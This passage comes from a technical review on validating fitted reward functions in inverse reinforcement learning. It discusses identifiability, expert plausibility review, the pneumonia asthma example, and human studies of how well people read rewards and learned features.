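The fitted reward easily beat the hand-set one, which gave +10 for stability and −200 for extreme deviations. But measuring the variety of states visited did almost as well without using a reward. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the gain of 0.005 is small and say they value the fitted reward more for explaining what went wrong on a flight than for detection. That use makes it more important for the weights to be right.

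The test also favoured scores based on the encoding, because the researchers kept an altered flight only if the alteration had reduced the time in state 13 by more than 5% in the affected segment. This excluded any deviations that the 27 states could not capture. A senior instructor pilot did confirm that the altered flights resembled real unstable approaches, which is a useful outside check.

### What makes a ratio of 1.6 correct

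The fitted weights were 1.12 for steady heading, 1.12 for steady speed and 0.69 for stable descent. Chen and colleagues write that the reward "correctly weights" the first two 1.6 times as heavily as the third, and cite the AUROC in the same passage. But scores that use no weights separate the flights about as well, so the AUROC cannot show that this ratio is correct.

The ratio of 1.6 is also the wrong number for an expert to judge, because it differs from the trade-off that the reward usually applies. State 13 has a reward of 5.52, which includes 2.59 from its own feature. An aircraft loses that bonus whichever quantity leaves the middle range. If it descends too fast, its reward falls to 1.91, a loss of 3.61. If only its heading or speed is off, the reward falls to 1.25, a loss of 4.27. In state 13, a heading or speed deviation therefore lowers the reward about 1.2 times as much as descending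 too fast.

Both ratios depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries. Suppose a maximum-entropy model treats each second as an independent choice between being inside and outside a range. If pilots are inside it 90% of the time, the fitted reward for being inside is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the researchers widen the range until it covers 99% of the same seconds, the reward rises to ln 99, or about 4.6, even though the pilots' behavior is unchanged.

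The study's weights follow this pattern. Vertical speed was outside its middle range about 7% of the time, compared with between 1% and 2% for heading and acceleration. Stable descent may have a lower weight because pilots care less about it, because it is harder to achieve, or because its range is relatively narrow. Chen and colleagues raise the last possibility when they discuss why most deviations involved vertical speed.

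Their stability checks mostly compare how different fits rank the 27 states, using Kendall's τ, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Change | Agreement between rankings (τ) | Outside the chosen encoding? |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the feature for state 13 | 1.00 | No, the ranges stay the same |
| Select between 10% and 50% of flights as expert | Above 0.91 | No |
| Start the fit from 15 random points | 0.89 on average | No |
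| Select expert flights by smoothness | 0.91 | Only when choosing the flights |

In the smoothness check, the strongest of the checks, the researchers chose a new set of expert flights by the variance of the raw measurements, without using the 27 states. Only 6.2% of flights were in both sets, yet the resulting rewards were similar. They take this as evidence that the result does not depend on their thresholds, but both fits used the same thresholds.

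The similarity is also less surprising because the original expert flights spent an average of 95.4% of their time in state 13, and the others spent 92.6%. Almost any selection from these flights would have similar feature totals and so produce a similar reward. The paper doesn't report a fit to randomly chosen flights or to the least smooth ones, either of which would have shown whether the check could fail.

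A stable ranking does not guarantee stable weights. The main results give the state 13 feature a weight of 2.59, but in a check that varied the discount factor, its weight stayed close to 1.58, even when the discount factor was the same as in the main fit. The paper does not explain the difference. The most direct test of the encoding would be to move its boundaries, for example by narrowing the middle range for vertical speed to 500 to 900 feet a minute, and see whether the ratio changed. None of the checks included this test.

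### Changing the environment

To test weights, researchers need a situation in which different weights predict different choices. Suppose roadworks add ten minutes to the ring road in the commuter example. The table compares several rewards that fit the original weekday mornings equally well.

| Weight per minute | Weight per turn | Ring road before | Ring road during roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
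| +0.16 | −0.11 | 80% | 95% |
| −0.05 | −0.43 | 80% | 70% |
| −0.14 | −0.55 | 80% | 51% |
| −0.69 | −1.39 | 80% | Under 1% |

An expert might approve any of the three rewards with negative weights, but a few weeks of roadworks could distinguish them. A ten-minute delay on both roads would not help, because every reward would still predict 80%.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case of a reward that fits behaviour without explaining it. If researchers set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses it, the model reproduces the agent's behaviour perfectly. The model would keep predicting 80% for the commuter, however long the roadworks made the journey.

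Economists often estimate people's preferences to predict what will happen after a change. Rawat and Rust describe work by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used them to calculate the effects of lowering it. Past tax rates had varied too little to show those effects directly. If Denmark lowered the tax, subsequent car sales would provide a test of those estimates that more data from the old system could not.

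Researchers can run such tests in simulations, where they also know the true reward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) studied agents that share a reward but act in different environments. In one experiment, agents crossed a grid while wind pushed them. The researchers fitted a reward to four experts, each used to a different wind pattern. The fitted reward was wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a new pattern.

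Successful transfer therefore does not prove that the reward is right. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with the observed experts will transfer to a new environment if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In that case, the right reward and every other compatible reward pass the transfer test, so the test cannot distinguish between them. Passing can still show that the model's other assumptions hold.

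Their second experiment used a standard economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The model had 400 states, and the researchers observed two firms whose productivity varied by different amounts. To check whether the firms' choices determined the reward, they calculated the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent constraints.

| Rewards allowed | Rank needed | Rank found | Reward determined? |
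|---|---|---|---|
| Any function of state and action | 799 | 552 | No |
| Weighted sum of three known features | 803 | 803 | Yes |

With no restriction on the reward, all the compatible rewards predicted the right behaviour for a third firm with much more variable productivity, but the reward could still vary in 247 ways besides the addition of a constant. When the researchers restricted the reward to the firm's output, existing capital and new investment, they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

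The feature list made it possible to settle on definite weights, which the behaviour alone could not do. This worked because the researchers had written the true reward and knew that the list was right. For a real firm, a wrong list could produce weights that were equally definite but wrong, and the error would go unnoticed unless a poor fit revealed it.

More observations do not always remove the need for such a list. Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the environment includes something that changes regardless of what the experts do, such as the weather or the stock market, no number of observed experts is enough to determine an unrestricted reward.

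The taxi records may already allow a useful test. The traffic reports included road closures, so researchers could fit the weights without the trips on which a closure blocked the usual route, then try to predict those detours. Researchers could test the pilots' weights on another route, but Chen and colleagues say they would need to re-estimate the boundaries of the 27 states there, so a feature such as "stable descent" might not mean the same thing.

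## When a review can go against a reward, and how well people read rewards

A model can predict held-out decisions well and still fail once people act on it. In the 1990s, people who read a simple medical model found a fault of this kind that no test on held-out patients would have revealed. Their discovery is the best argument for plausibility review. But a reviewer also has to work out what behaviour a reward would produce, and several experiments suggest that many people find this hard.

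### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each feature a readable weight.

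Another, less accurate program produced simple rules from the data, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tend to admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have withheld from asthma patients the treatment that kept their risk low.

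Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because those with asthma had received the same prompt treatment. The team decided not to use the neural networks. If the rule-based program had found the asthma pattern, the networks had surely found it too, along with others that nobody could see. Logistic regression had also given asthma a weight that lowered risk, but the team could find that weight and change it.

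Like the misleading weight on distance from the kerb, this fault comes from an omitted feature. The models left out how quickly and intensively the hospital treated each patient, so the asthma weight absorbed the benefit of the treatment. People noticed this error, which moved the weight away from what they expected, whereas the error in the kerb example moved the weight towards what a driving instructor would expect.

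Caruana remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule. The doctors contributed their knowledge of how hospitals treated these patients, which was not among the 46 features. Their explanation also included a claim that someone could check in admission records, by comparing how soon patients with and without asthma reached intensive care.

Caruana adds that whether the rule is right depends on its use. An insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should use it, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. A fitted reward can likewise serve as a description of the agent or as instructions for a machine, so a reviewer needs to know which one they are approving.

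If a doctor says that asthma should raise the risk and the team changes the weight by hand to match, the doctor's approval of the new weight is no evidence that it is right. Deleting the feature may be worse, because a related feature such as wheezing could carry part of the same pattern, and the reviewer would see no odd weight in the list. Caruana argues that teams should keep such variables and edit the model instead.

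### What economists do with a wrong sign

Economists often find that a coefficient in a fitted equation has the opposite sign from the one they expected. Kennedy (2005), in *Oh No! I Got the Wrong Sign! What Should I Do?*, collects 40 examples of misleading signs and explains how they arise. He calls a wrong sign a "friendly message" that some detective work is needed.

A reviewer may object to a correct reward weight because they forget that it describes the effect of changing one feature while the other listed features stay fixed. The same misreading can happen with an equation for house prices that includes floor area, where a family room may have a negative coefficient. The coefficient compares houses of equal area, so a house with a family room has less space for everything else. It doesn't mean that adding a family room to a house lowers its price.

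In other cases the sign exposes a fault in the data or the equation. In one study, women who smoked were more likely than non-smokers to be alive 20 years later, because the smokers in the sample were mostly younger. Adding age to the equation solved the problem. In another, American states with more doctors per person appeared to have higher infant mortality. The cause was a single observation, the District of Columbia, which has many doctors and also pockets of extreme poverty.

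Kennedy also reports an anecdote about economists who spent a seminar explaining a wrong sign, then discovered that their software had reversed the coding of the outcome. A reviewer who explains an odd reward weight likewise risks finding a convincing explanation for a result that does not exist.

More formally, Kennedy treats the sign of an important coefficient as a test of the whole model. If the sign is significantly wrong, the researcher rejects the model. He points out that the power of this test, its chance of rejecting a model that really is wrong, is hard to determine because a model can be wrong in so many ways. That unknown power also determines what an expected sign is worth. Suppose a right model produces a significantly wrong sign 5% of the time and a wrong model does so 50% of the time. Then

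L(expected sign) = 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9

whereas a wrong sign is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10 times as likely if the model is wrong. With a power of only 20%, the likelihood ratio of an expected sign falls to about 1.2, but a wrong sign is still four times as likely under a wrong model.

A wrong sign can tempt researchers to adjust the equation until the sign comes out right. Like Cronbach and Meehl, Kennedy warns that the data that prompted such a change can't also be used to test it. If nobody can find a fault in a wrong-signed result, he recommends trying to publish it. One of his examples is Card and Krueger's finding that employment rose after an increase in the minimum wage, when standard theory predicted a fall.

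The doctors and the economists had definite expectations, and the fitted models could have contradicted them. The same was true of Chang and colleagues' linear reward, with its reversed slopes. It was not true of the ventilator study, because its researchers had restricted all seven weights to positive values. A reviewer's expectation also has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. A fitted weight can contradict "asthma raises the risk of death", but "asthma matters" would have passed whether the weight was positive or negative.

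### Expected signs get less scrutiny

This kind of detective work starts with a surprising result, so it may miss an error that produces the expected one. Kennedy gives the example of Levitt's 1997 finding that extra police significantly reduced crime, as most people would expect. Five years later, McCrary pointed out that Levitt had multiplied by a correction factor when he should have divided by it. With the mistake fixed, the effect was no longer significant.

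In an older experiment, some schoolchildren received free milk for six months and others did not, and the two groups' weight gains differed significantly. But teachers had tended to give the milk to poorer children, and the researchers weighed everyone in winter clothes at the start and in spring clothes at the end. The richer children had worn heavier winter clothes, so changing clothes reduced their measured weight more, which made the milk look more effective than it was. Anyone who believed that milk helps children grow had little reason to check whether clothing had affected the result.

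Investigating only surprising weights can introduce a bias. Suppose the agent doesn't care about a feature, so its true weight is 0, but errors in the fit move the weight to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The reviewer expects a positive weight. If the researchers investigate every −1 and correct it to 0 but accept every +1, the average weight they publish is +0.5, although the original errors averaged zero. The review corrects half of the errors but shifts the average published weight away from the agent's priorities and toward the reviewer's beliefs.

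The pneumonia data may contain an error of this kind. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer model to data from 14,199 of the patients, with a curve for each feature and a heat map for certain pairs of features. In this model, cancer greatly increased the risk of death, which they attributed to the illness itself and its treatment. But if doctors treated pneumonia less aggressively in patients who were already dying of cancer, the weight on cancer would include the effect of that decision, just as the weight on asthma included the effect of prompt care. They did not raise this possibility for cancer, where the result was expected.

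They did raise it for two other features. In the newer model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk of death, and they suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had recognised either pattern in the 1990s. Both patterns were implausible, and a doctor would probably have questioned them as quickly as the asthma rule. According to Caruana, the team missed the chest-pain pattern because the rule-based program had not produced a rule about it. So an implausible error can survive a review if the reviewer never sees it.

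A careful reader can also find a lot in the newer model. Its curve for heart rate looked strange, and the researchers discovered that the data contained no recorded rates between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently considered rates in that range normal and entered them as zero, along with rates they hadn't measured. The risk of death also jumped at age 67, perhaps because people had retired and their insurance or activity had changed. It jumped again at 86, perhaps because doctors treated very old patients differently or because of noise. Caruana and colleagues say that separating real effects from such artefacts would take further analysis, and that the curves would change if they added or removed features.

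One remedy for selective scrutiny is to investigate a random sample of the weights that nobody finds surprising. This would take time, but it would give an expected weight some chance of failing review.

### Choosing between two rewards

The reviewers so far have understood what they were reading, but reviewers may misunderstand a reward because it affects behaviour only through the total reward an agent can collect over time. A weight on asthma changes a patient's predicted risk directly, whereas to judge a reward of 1.5 for some state, a reader has to consider how often the agent could return to that state and what it would give up by doing so.

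Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested whether practitioners could do this. They recruited 11 people who had all done reinforcement learning research. The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty.

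Only two features matter, hunger and thirst, and the participants knew both. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination. Participants compared pairs of rewards such as this one:

| State of the agent | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −5 | −5 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 5 | 5 |
| Steps without hunger after training, out of 200 | 31.6 | 1.2 |

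The participants did not see the last row. Both rewards put the four states in the same sensible order, and they differ in one number. But under Reward B, an agent can stand by the water and collect 1.5 points at almost every step without ever eating, and agents trained on Reward B hardly ate. Some agents trained on Reward A also did badly, but it was clearly the better choice.

Muslimani and colleagues showed participants video clips of 12 recorded runs and told them that a domain expert had ranked the runs from best to worst. Participants then made four choices in each of three conditions. In one, they saw only the rewards, the ranking and the clips. In another, they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking. In the third, they saw all of this and a chart of the disagreements.

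| Information about each reward | Better reward chosen |
|---|---|
| The numbers alone | 65% |
| Numbers and agreement score | 93% |
| Numbers, score and chart | 95% |

With the numbers alone, 55% of the participants did no better than chance. One of them wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Six participants chose worse without the score than with it, even though they spent longer.

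However, three of the 11 made all four choices correctly from the numbers alone. A person who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of doing so, and the chance that three or more of 11 guessers would is about 3%. Some people can probably read rewards of this kind, and a short test with known answers could help find them before a review.

The improvement with the score is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers generated the ranking from the number of steps without hunger instead of asking a human expert. They used the same measure to decide which reward was better, so the score contained information about the right answer that a real expert's ranking might lack. The poor results without the score are not affected by this problem, though they come from only 11 people and one small task.

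### Judging states one at a time

An earlier study of the same task, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), suggests why people go wrong. Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to write a reward and train an agent with it. Participants could try several rewards before submitting one, and had a chance of a $10 bonus if their agent did well. The researchers then calculated the best behaviour under each submitted reward.

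Of the submitted rewards, 83% led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when the two were as far apart as possible. The rewards were supposed to work in every layout, so the other 53% failed to specify the task.

Speaking aloud as they worked, 83% of participants described setting rewards by how good each state was in itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, that being hungry and thirsty was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The participant assigned 1 to the best state, −1 to the worst, 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, which makes drinking forever the optimal behaviour.

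A rough calculation shows why. In the worst layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water:

| Part of a trip to the food | Steps | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | about 10 | at most 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9 |
| Whole trip | about 28 | at most 3.7 |

An agent that stays at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4 points if it is never thirsty, and about 4.8 if it is thirsty a tenth of the time. Either way, it does better by not eating. The table overstates the value of the trip because it ignores the chance that the agent becomes thirsty on the way out and has to turn back.

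Each number looks reasonable by itself. A reviewer who compared the four states would probably approve the numbers, and the mistake only appears when someone adds up the points. The total also depends on the layout, which a table of weights does not show. If the food were much closer, the same weights could make the trip worthwhile.

Knowing about the problem was not always enough to avoid it. One participant explained that if an agent received a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, it would collect points at the water instead of searching for food. The same participant submitted a reward that gave 0.5 points for that state, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

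Booth and colleagues' participants wrote rewards rather than reviewing other people's, so the 53% does not estimate how often reviewers make mistakes. But a reviewer who judges states one at a time would miss the same faults. Clinical reviewers may be especially likely to read rewards this way, because doctors are used to judging whether a patient's present condition is better or worse than another. The intensivist in Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's study was comparing states when he compared the penalty for bad creatinine with the penalty for low blood pressure. His objection may have been right, but it did not address how long a patient would spend in each state.

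### Whether readable models help people catch errors

Researchers often prefer a short list of weights because they expect readers to notice when something is wrong with it. Experiments on other readable models only partly support this expectation.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants saw the model's coefficients.

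People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were better at guessing its predictions, so they understood something about it. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and didn't account for how unusual this combination was, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to the national level, had the same result.

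The researchers suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and among them the difference between those who saw the coefficients and those who didn't essentially disappeared. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. A reviewer of a reward could similarly write down the weights they expect before seeing the fitted ones.

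The bathroom coefficient also had the expected sign. It may have given people a reason to accept the high price, since extra bathrooms make apartments more valuable. However, these experiments measured whether people corrected single predictions, not whether they could spot a wrong coefficient.

Kaur, Nori and colleagues came closer to a plausibility review in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person had a high income, and charts of how each feature affected the prediction. The researchers had prepared six problems for the data scientists to find. For one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a sharp spike in the age chart.

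On average, participants found 2.5 of the six, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as a success. Four of the 11 noticed the spike at 38, and only one noticed that three job categories duplicated one another. Yet participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

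Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them false charts, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. This resembles showing reviewers a decoy reward, one that is deliberately wrong, to see whether they approve it too. People who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less willing to deploy it and not significantly more likely to mention a suspicion about it. Some made up stories to explain the false charts.

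Willingness to deploy is an imperfect measure here because only the charts were false. The model was accurate, and some participants said they relied on its accuracy. A plausibility review tests the weights, so the fall in confidence is the more relevant result. It suggests that a review should ask reviewers to rate the weights on a scale, since a reviewer with real doubts may still say yes when asked whether to go ahead.

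### Circularity and misreading are separate faults

In the hunger task, many people chose the wrong reward even though the feature list included both things the task depended on, hunger and thirst. Someone who reads rewards perfectly can still approve a flawed one if the designers left something out that the reader also overlooks. The driving instructor, for example, could read the fitted kerb weight correctly and still approve it.

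The invented approval rates used earlier can show how the faults combine: 90% for right rewards, and for wrong ones either 20% (an independent reviewer) or 80% (one who shares the designers' assumptions). Now suppose that some reviewers understand only a share of the rewards they see and approve half of the rest at random. In a choice between two rewards, a person who understands 30% of the pairs and guesses the others would be right 65% of the time, which matches the result that Muslimani and colleagues found. Applying that 30% to a plausibility review gives these likelihood ratios for an approval:

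| Reviewer | Understands every reward | Understands 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the designers | 4.50 | 1.51 |
| Shares the designers' assumptions | 1.13 | 1.05 |

Teaching people to read rewards would triple the value of an independent reviewer's approval, but would add almost nothing to the value of approval from a reviewer who shares the designers' assumptions. Replacing that reviewer with an independent one helps much more if the new reviewer can read the reward. The figure of 1.51 falls to 1.30 if reviewers approve 90% of the rewards they don't understand, which is closer to how some of Kaur and colleagues' participants behaved.

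## Where the designers' assumptions go when features are learned

An expert's approval is weak evidence for a reward if the expert and the designers already agreed on which features matter. An obvious remedy is to let an algorithm find the features, so that nobody's beliefs about the agent determine which ones are included. Researchers have worked on this since the 2000s, mainly because good features are hard to write rather than to make reviews more independent. Their methods remove some of the designers' choices, but people still make others.

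| Source of the features | What goes in | What comes out | What people still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of simple facts | A long list of facts about each state | Weighted rules that join several facts | Which facts are on the list |
| A neural network | Sensor data and recorded behaviour | A cost for each place | The sensor channels and whose behaviour to record |
| Lessons from a person | Movements that show a feature getting weaker | A separate network for each feature | Which features to teach |
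| A language model | Examples or a description of the task | Program code | The examples, the description and the model |
| Preference rankings | Videos in order of preference | Numbers with no names | The videos and the person who ranks them |

### Combining facts from a supplied list

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) starts with a large collection of simple facts about each state, called component features. Its algorithm selects the facts that seem relevant to the recorded behaviour and joins them with "and". On a simulated highway, it could combine "driving at top speed" and "close to a police car" into a single feature.

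They compared their method with several others on two simulated drivers. These are the results for the more law-abiding one, with speeds on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Method | Actions predicted wrongly | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | – | 2.41 |
| Feature construction | 22.9% | 2.31 |
| Boosted maximum margin, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 2.41 |
| Maximum margin | 27.0% | 1.07 |
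| Abbeel and Ng's method | 38.6% | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 1.05 |

According to Levine and colleagues, irrelevant facts overwhelmed the maximum-margin methods, which cannot ignore them. Designers who use such methods have a good reason to list only facts they believe are relevant. If a method can ignore irrelevant facts, designers can also include facts whose relevance they have no opinion about, which makes expert review less circular.

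The boosted method started from a speed feature that the researchers chose because they knew the other methods got speed wrong. It matched the driver's average speed and predicted almost as well as feature construction. But when the researchers watched a video of its driving, they saw that the car sometimes sped in the right lane, which the real driver avoided.

Feature construction still fails if the right facts are not on the list. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013), which extended the approach, assumes that a domain expert supplies every fact that might influence the reward. Its version of the highway had 31 facts about the car's speed, its lane and its distance from four kinds of vehicle. A rule can include a fact, include its opposite or leave it out, so there are up to 3³¹ possible rules, or about 600 trillion. No rule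 can take rain into account, because rain is not among the 31 facts.

With so many possible rules, a wrong reward has far more ways to look odd than it does with five features whose signs the designers have fixed. Whether a reviewer would object is another matter. In one test, Choi and Kim scattered coloured objects over a grid and wrote the true reward themselves. The agent gained 1 point near objects of both the first and second colours and lost 2 points near the first colour alone. No other colour mattered. Their method summarised the behaviour in four weighted rules, where the earlier algorithm needed 21, but two of the four mentioned a third colour. Adding up the weights gives these rewards:

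| Agent's position | True reward | Learned, third colour close | Learned, third colour far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the first and second colours | 1 | 8.6 | 9.1 |
| Near the first colour only | −2 | −18.8 | −11.0 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The main pattern is right, but the learned penalty is 2.2 times the bonus near the third colour and 1.2 times away from it, while the true penalty is always twice the bonus. Nobody has a view on whether a coloured square should matter, but if the third colour had stood for schools, a reviewer could easily have explained why drivers behave differently near them.

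Choi and Kim also applied the method to taxi routes in San Francisco, using facts about road type, speed limit, lanes and turns. They allowed only negative weights. Restricting the sign of the weights does less harm here than in the ventilator study, because the algorithm can use the opposite of any fact. For example, it can express a preference for motorways as a penalty on "not a motorway".

### Learning a cost map from sensor data

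In *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) used the maximum-entropy method to train a neural network to turn laser scans of a vehicle's surroundings into a map of driving costs, without a list of hand-designed features. Over a year, 13 people drove a modified golf cart along the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England, and the researchers extracted more than 25,000 short trajectories from these drives.

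The network's inputs were hand-designed features calculated from the laser scans, although Wulfmeier and colleagues describe this as learning from raw sensor measurements. The researchers divided the ground into cells 25 centimetres wide and calculated three numbers for each: the average height of the laser points, how much their height varied, and whether the laser had reached the cell. The team's existing hand-made cost map also used the last two, treating cells with large height variation as obstacles and unseen cells as impassable.

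Learning did remove one of the designers' assumptions. The hand-made map relied on accurately aligned lasers, and an error of as little as one degree could fill the road ahead with obstacles that did not exist. The researchers tested both maps on paths that people had driven and on artificial paths that ended in a collision. Neither map accepted any of the collisions, but they differed in how many good paths they rejected:

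| Cost map | Good paths rejected, lasers aligned | Good paths rejected, lasers misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 44% | 97% |
| Learned | 21% | 53% |

The network coped better with misaligned lasers because its training data showed people driving straight through the false obstacles.

The training data also introduced assumptions. People mostly drove along the middle of paths, so the network had little evidence about the edges, and the learned maps blurred the boundaries of obstacles. Pedestrians appear in the laser data but not in the learned cost map, because the researchers left moving obstacles to another part of the planning system. A reviewer who did not know this might reject the map for ignoring people.

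Demonstrations correct the network only near places that people drove or that the planner considered. To fill in the rest, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, first trained the network to copy the hand-made map, then refined it on the demonstrations. Lower numbers are better on both measures:

| Cost map | Distance between predicted and real paths | Negative log-likelihood of real paths |
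|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 0.286 | 56.4 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.218 | 47.5 |
| Copied from the hand-made map, then refined | 0.182 | 46.8 |

The designers' knowledge improved the predictions, and the demonstrations also corrected some of the designers' mistakes. The hand-made map marked gentle slopes as obstacles and missed some stairs because it identified obstacles by the range of heights in a cell. The refined network classified both correctly.

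Where nobody drove, the refined map depends heavily on what the network copied from the hand-made map. Wulfmeier and colleagues inspected the maps by eye and preferred the refined network's because it showed sharper obstacle boundaries and fewer artefacts. The hand-made map has sharp boundaries by design, so a network that had learned to copy it would probably produce them too. A reviewer who approved the map in areas where nobody drove would largely be approving the designers' original work.

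Some errors were easier to see. All the learned maps showed extra obstacles from about 13 metres away, the length of the demonstrations, and a driver would notice at once that these obstacles were not real. The researchers also note that grass and pathways can look very similar in the laser features, although the vehicle should stay off the grass. A camera might distinguish them, but the network had no camera input, and leaving out a sensor channel has the same effect as leaving out a feature.

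### Teaching a robot one feature at a time

A network that learns from demonstrations has to learn at the same time which things matter and how much. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu and colleagues separate these two steps. A person first teaches the robot each feature individually, and the robot then fits weights to those features.

To teach a feature, the person guides the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, such as from directly above a laptop to a comfortable distance away. The researchers call this a feature trace. The person does not have to supply any numbers, only an order. If φ(s) is the network's value for the feature in state s, the probability that s has more of the feature than another state s′ is

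P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

Training raises this probability for every pair in which s came earlier in the trace. A trace of 31 states contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 such pairs, so a few traces provide a lot of data. Training also pushes the starting points of all traces towards the same high value and the end points towards the same low value.

When the researchers taught the features themselves, four traces were enough for simple ones such as height above the table. A feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more, and the network still captured only its general shape. The researchers also had to give the network either positions or orientations, because it picked up accidental correlations between them when it received both. Someone therefore had to know beforehand that keeping a cup upright depends on orientation.

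Twelve people with technical backgrounds then tried the method in a simulator. Each gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, closeness to a laptop and closeness to a person. The researchers compared the resulting features with the correct formulas at 10,000 positions. The participants' features had much smaller errors than an untrained network's and did not differ significantly from features the researchers had taught (p = 0.096). Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that, in such a small study, this does not show that the two groups taught equally well.

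Participants who did better than average on all three features were more confident, before seeing any results, that the robot had learned correctly. So a teacher's opinion may be some evidence of whether a lesson worked.

However, the researchers told the participants which features to teach. The study therefore shows that people can teach a concept that someone has explained to them, but not whether they would have picked the right concepts. When a robot's existing features cannot explain a person's correction, the robot asks for a new feature, and Bobu and colleagues assume that the person knows what they were trying to correct. This is reasonable for a cup of coffee and a laptop, but less so for an intensive-care doctor, who may forget the aim of keeping a vasopressor dose low and so not teach it. A colleague who reviews the result may not notice that the aim is missing. The circularity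 can therefore return through the choice of what to teach, even though the designers no longer define the features.

In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) extend the approach to features whose importance depends on the situation. For example, a robot's distance from a stove matters only when the stove is hot. They keep the weights constant and replace each feature φ with a calibrated feature φ′(φ(s), s), a network whose output also depends on the rest of the state. If the stove is off, the network should give every distance the same value. A person teaches it this by comparing two states at a time and either picking the one in which the robot better respects a named feature or judging them equal.

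With simulated people, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. In a study, 12 real participants could teach their own preferences about context, and those preferences differed, so one person's approval may not hold for another.

A calibrated blood-pressure feature could let the acceptable blood pressure depend on urine output, which the additive reward in the intensive-care studies could not do. But reviewers would then learn less from a table of weights, because part of the trade-off would be inside the network. A reviewer might approve a large weight on blood pressure without realising that the feature barely changed for some patients.

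The method also assumes that context changes how much a feature matters but not the person's underlying priorities. Someone who cares less about safety when they are late violates this assumption. The fitted model might attribute the change to the features, and the weights would still represent the person's concern for safety as constant.

### Rewards written as code

Language models can write reward features without any lessons or hand-made list. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the whole reward as a Python program. The model is given examples of expert and random behaviour, and writes programs that should score the expert's states higher. The system tests each program, shows the model the states the program scored wrongly, and prompts it to revise the program. The system keeps the best programs and repeats the process. For some tasks, it also trains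 an agent on the best program and adds that agent's behaviour to the examples of what not to do.

The programs often work well. On a simulated hopping robot, agents trained on them earned an average of 2,143 points under the true reward, compared with 2,212 for agents trained on the true reward. In a collection of grid-world tasks, such as opening a door of a given colour, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough to produce programs that perfectly separated expert states from other states in test data.

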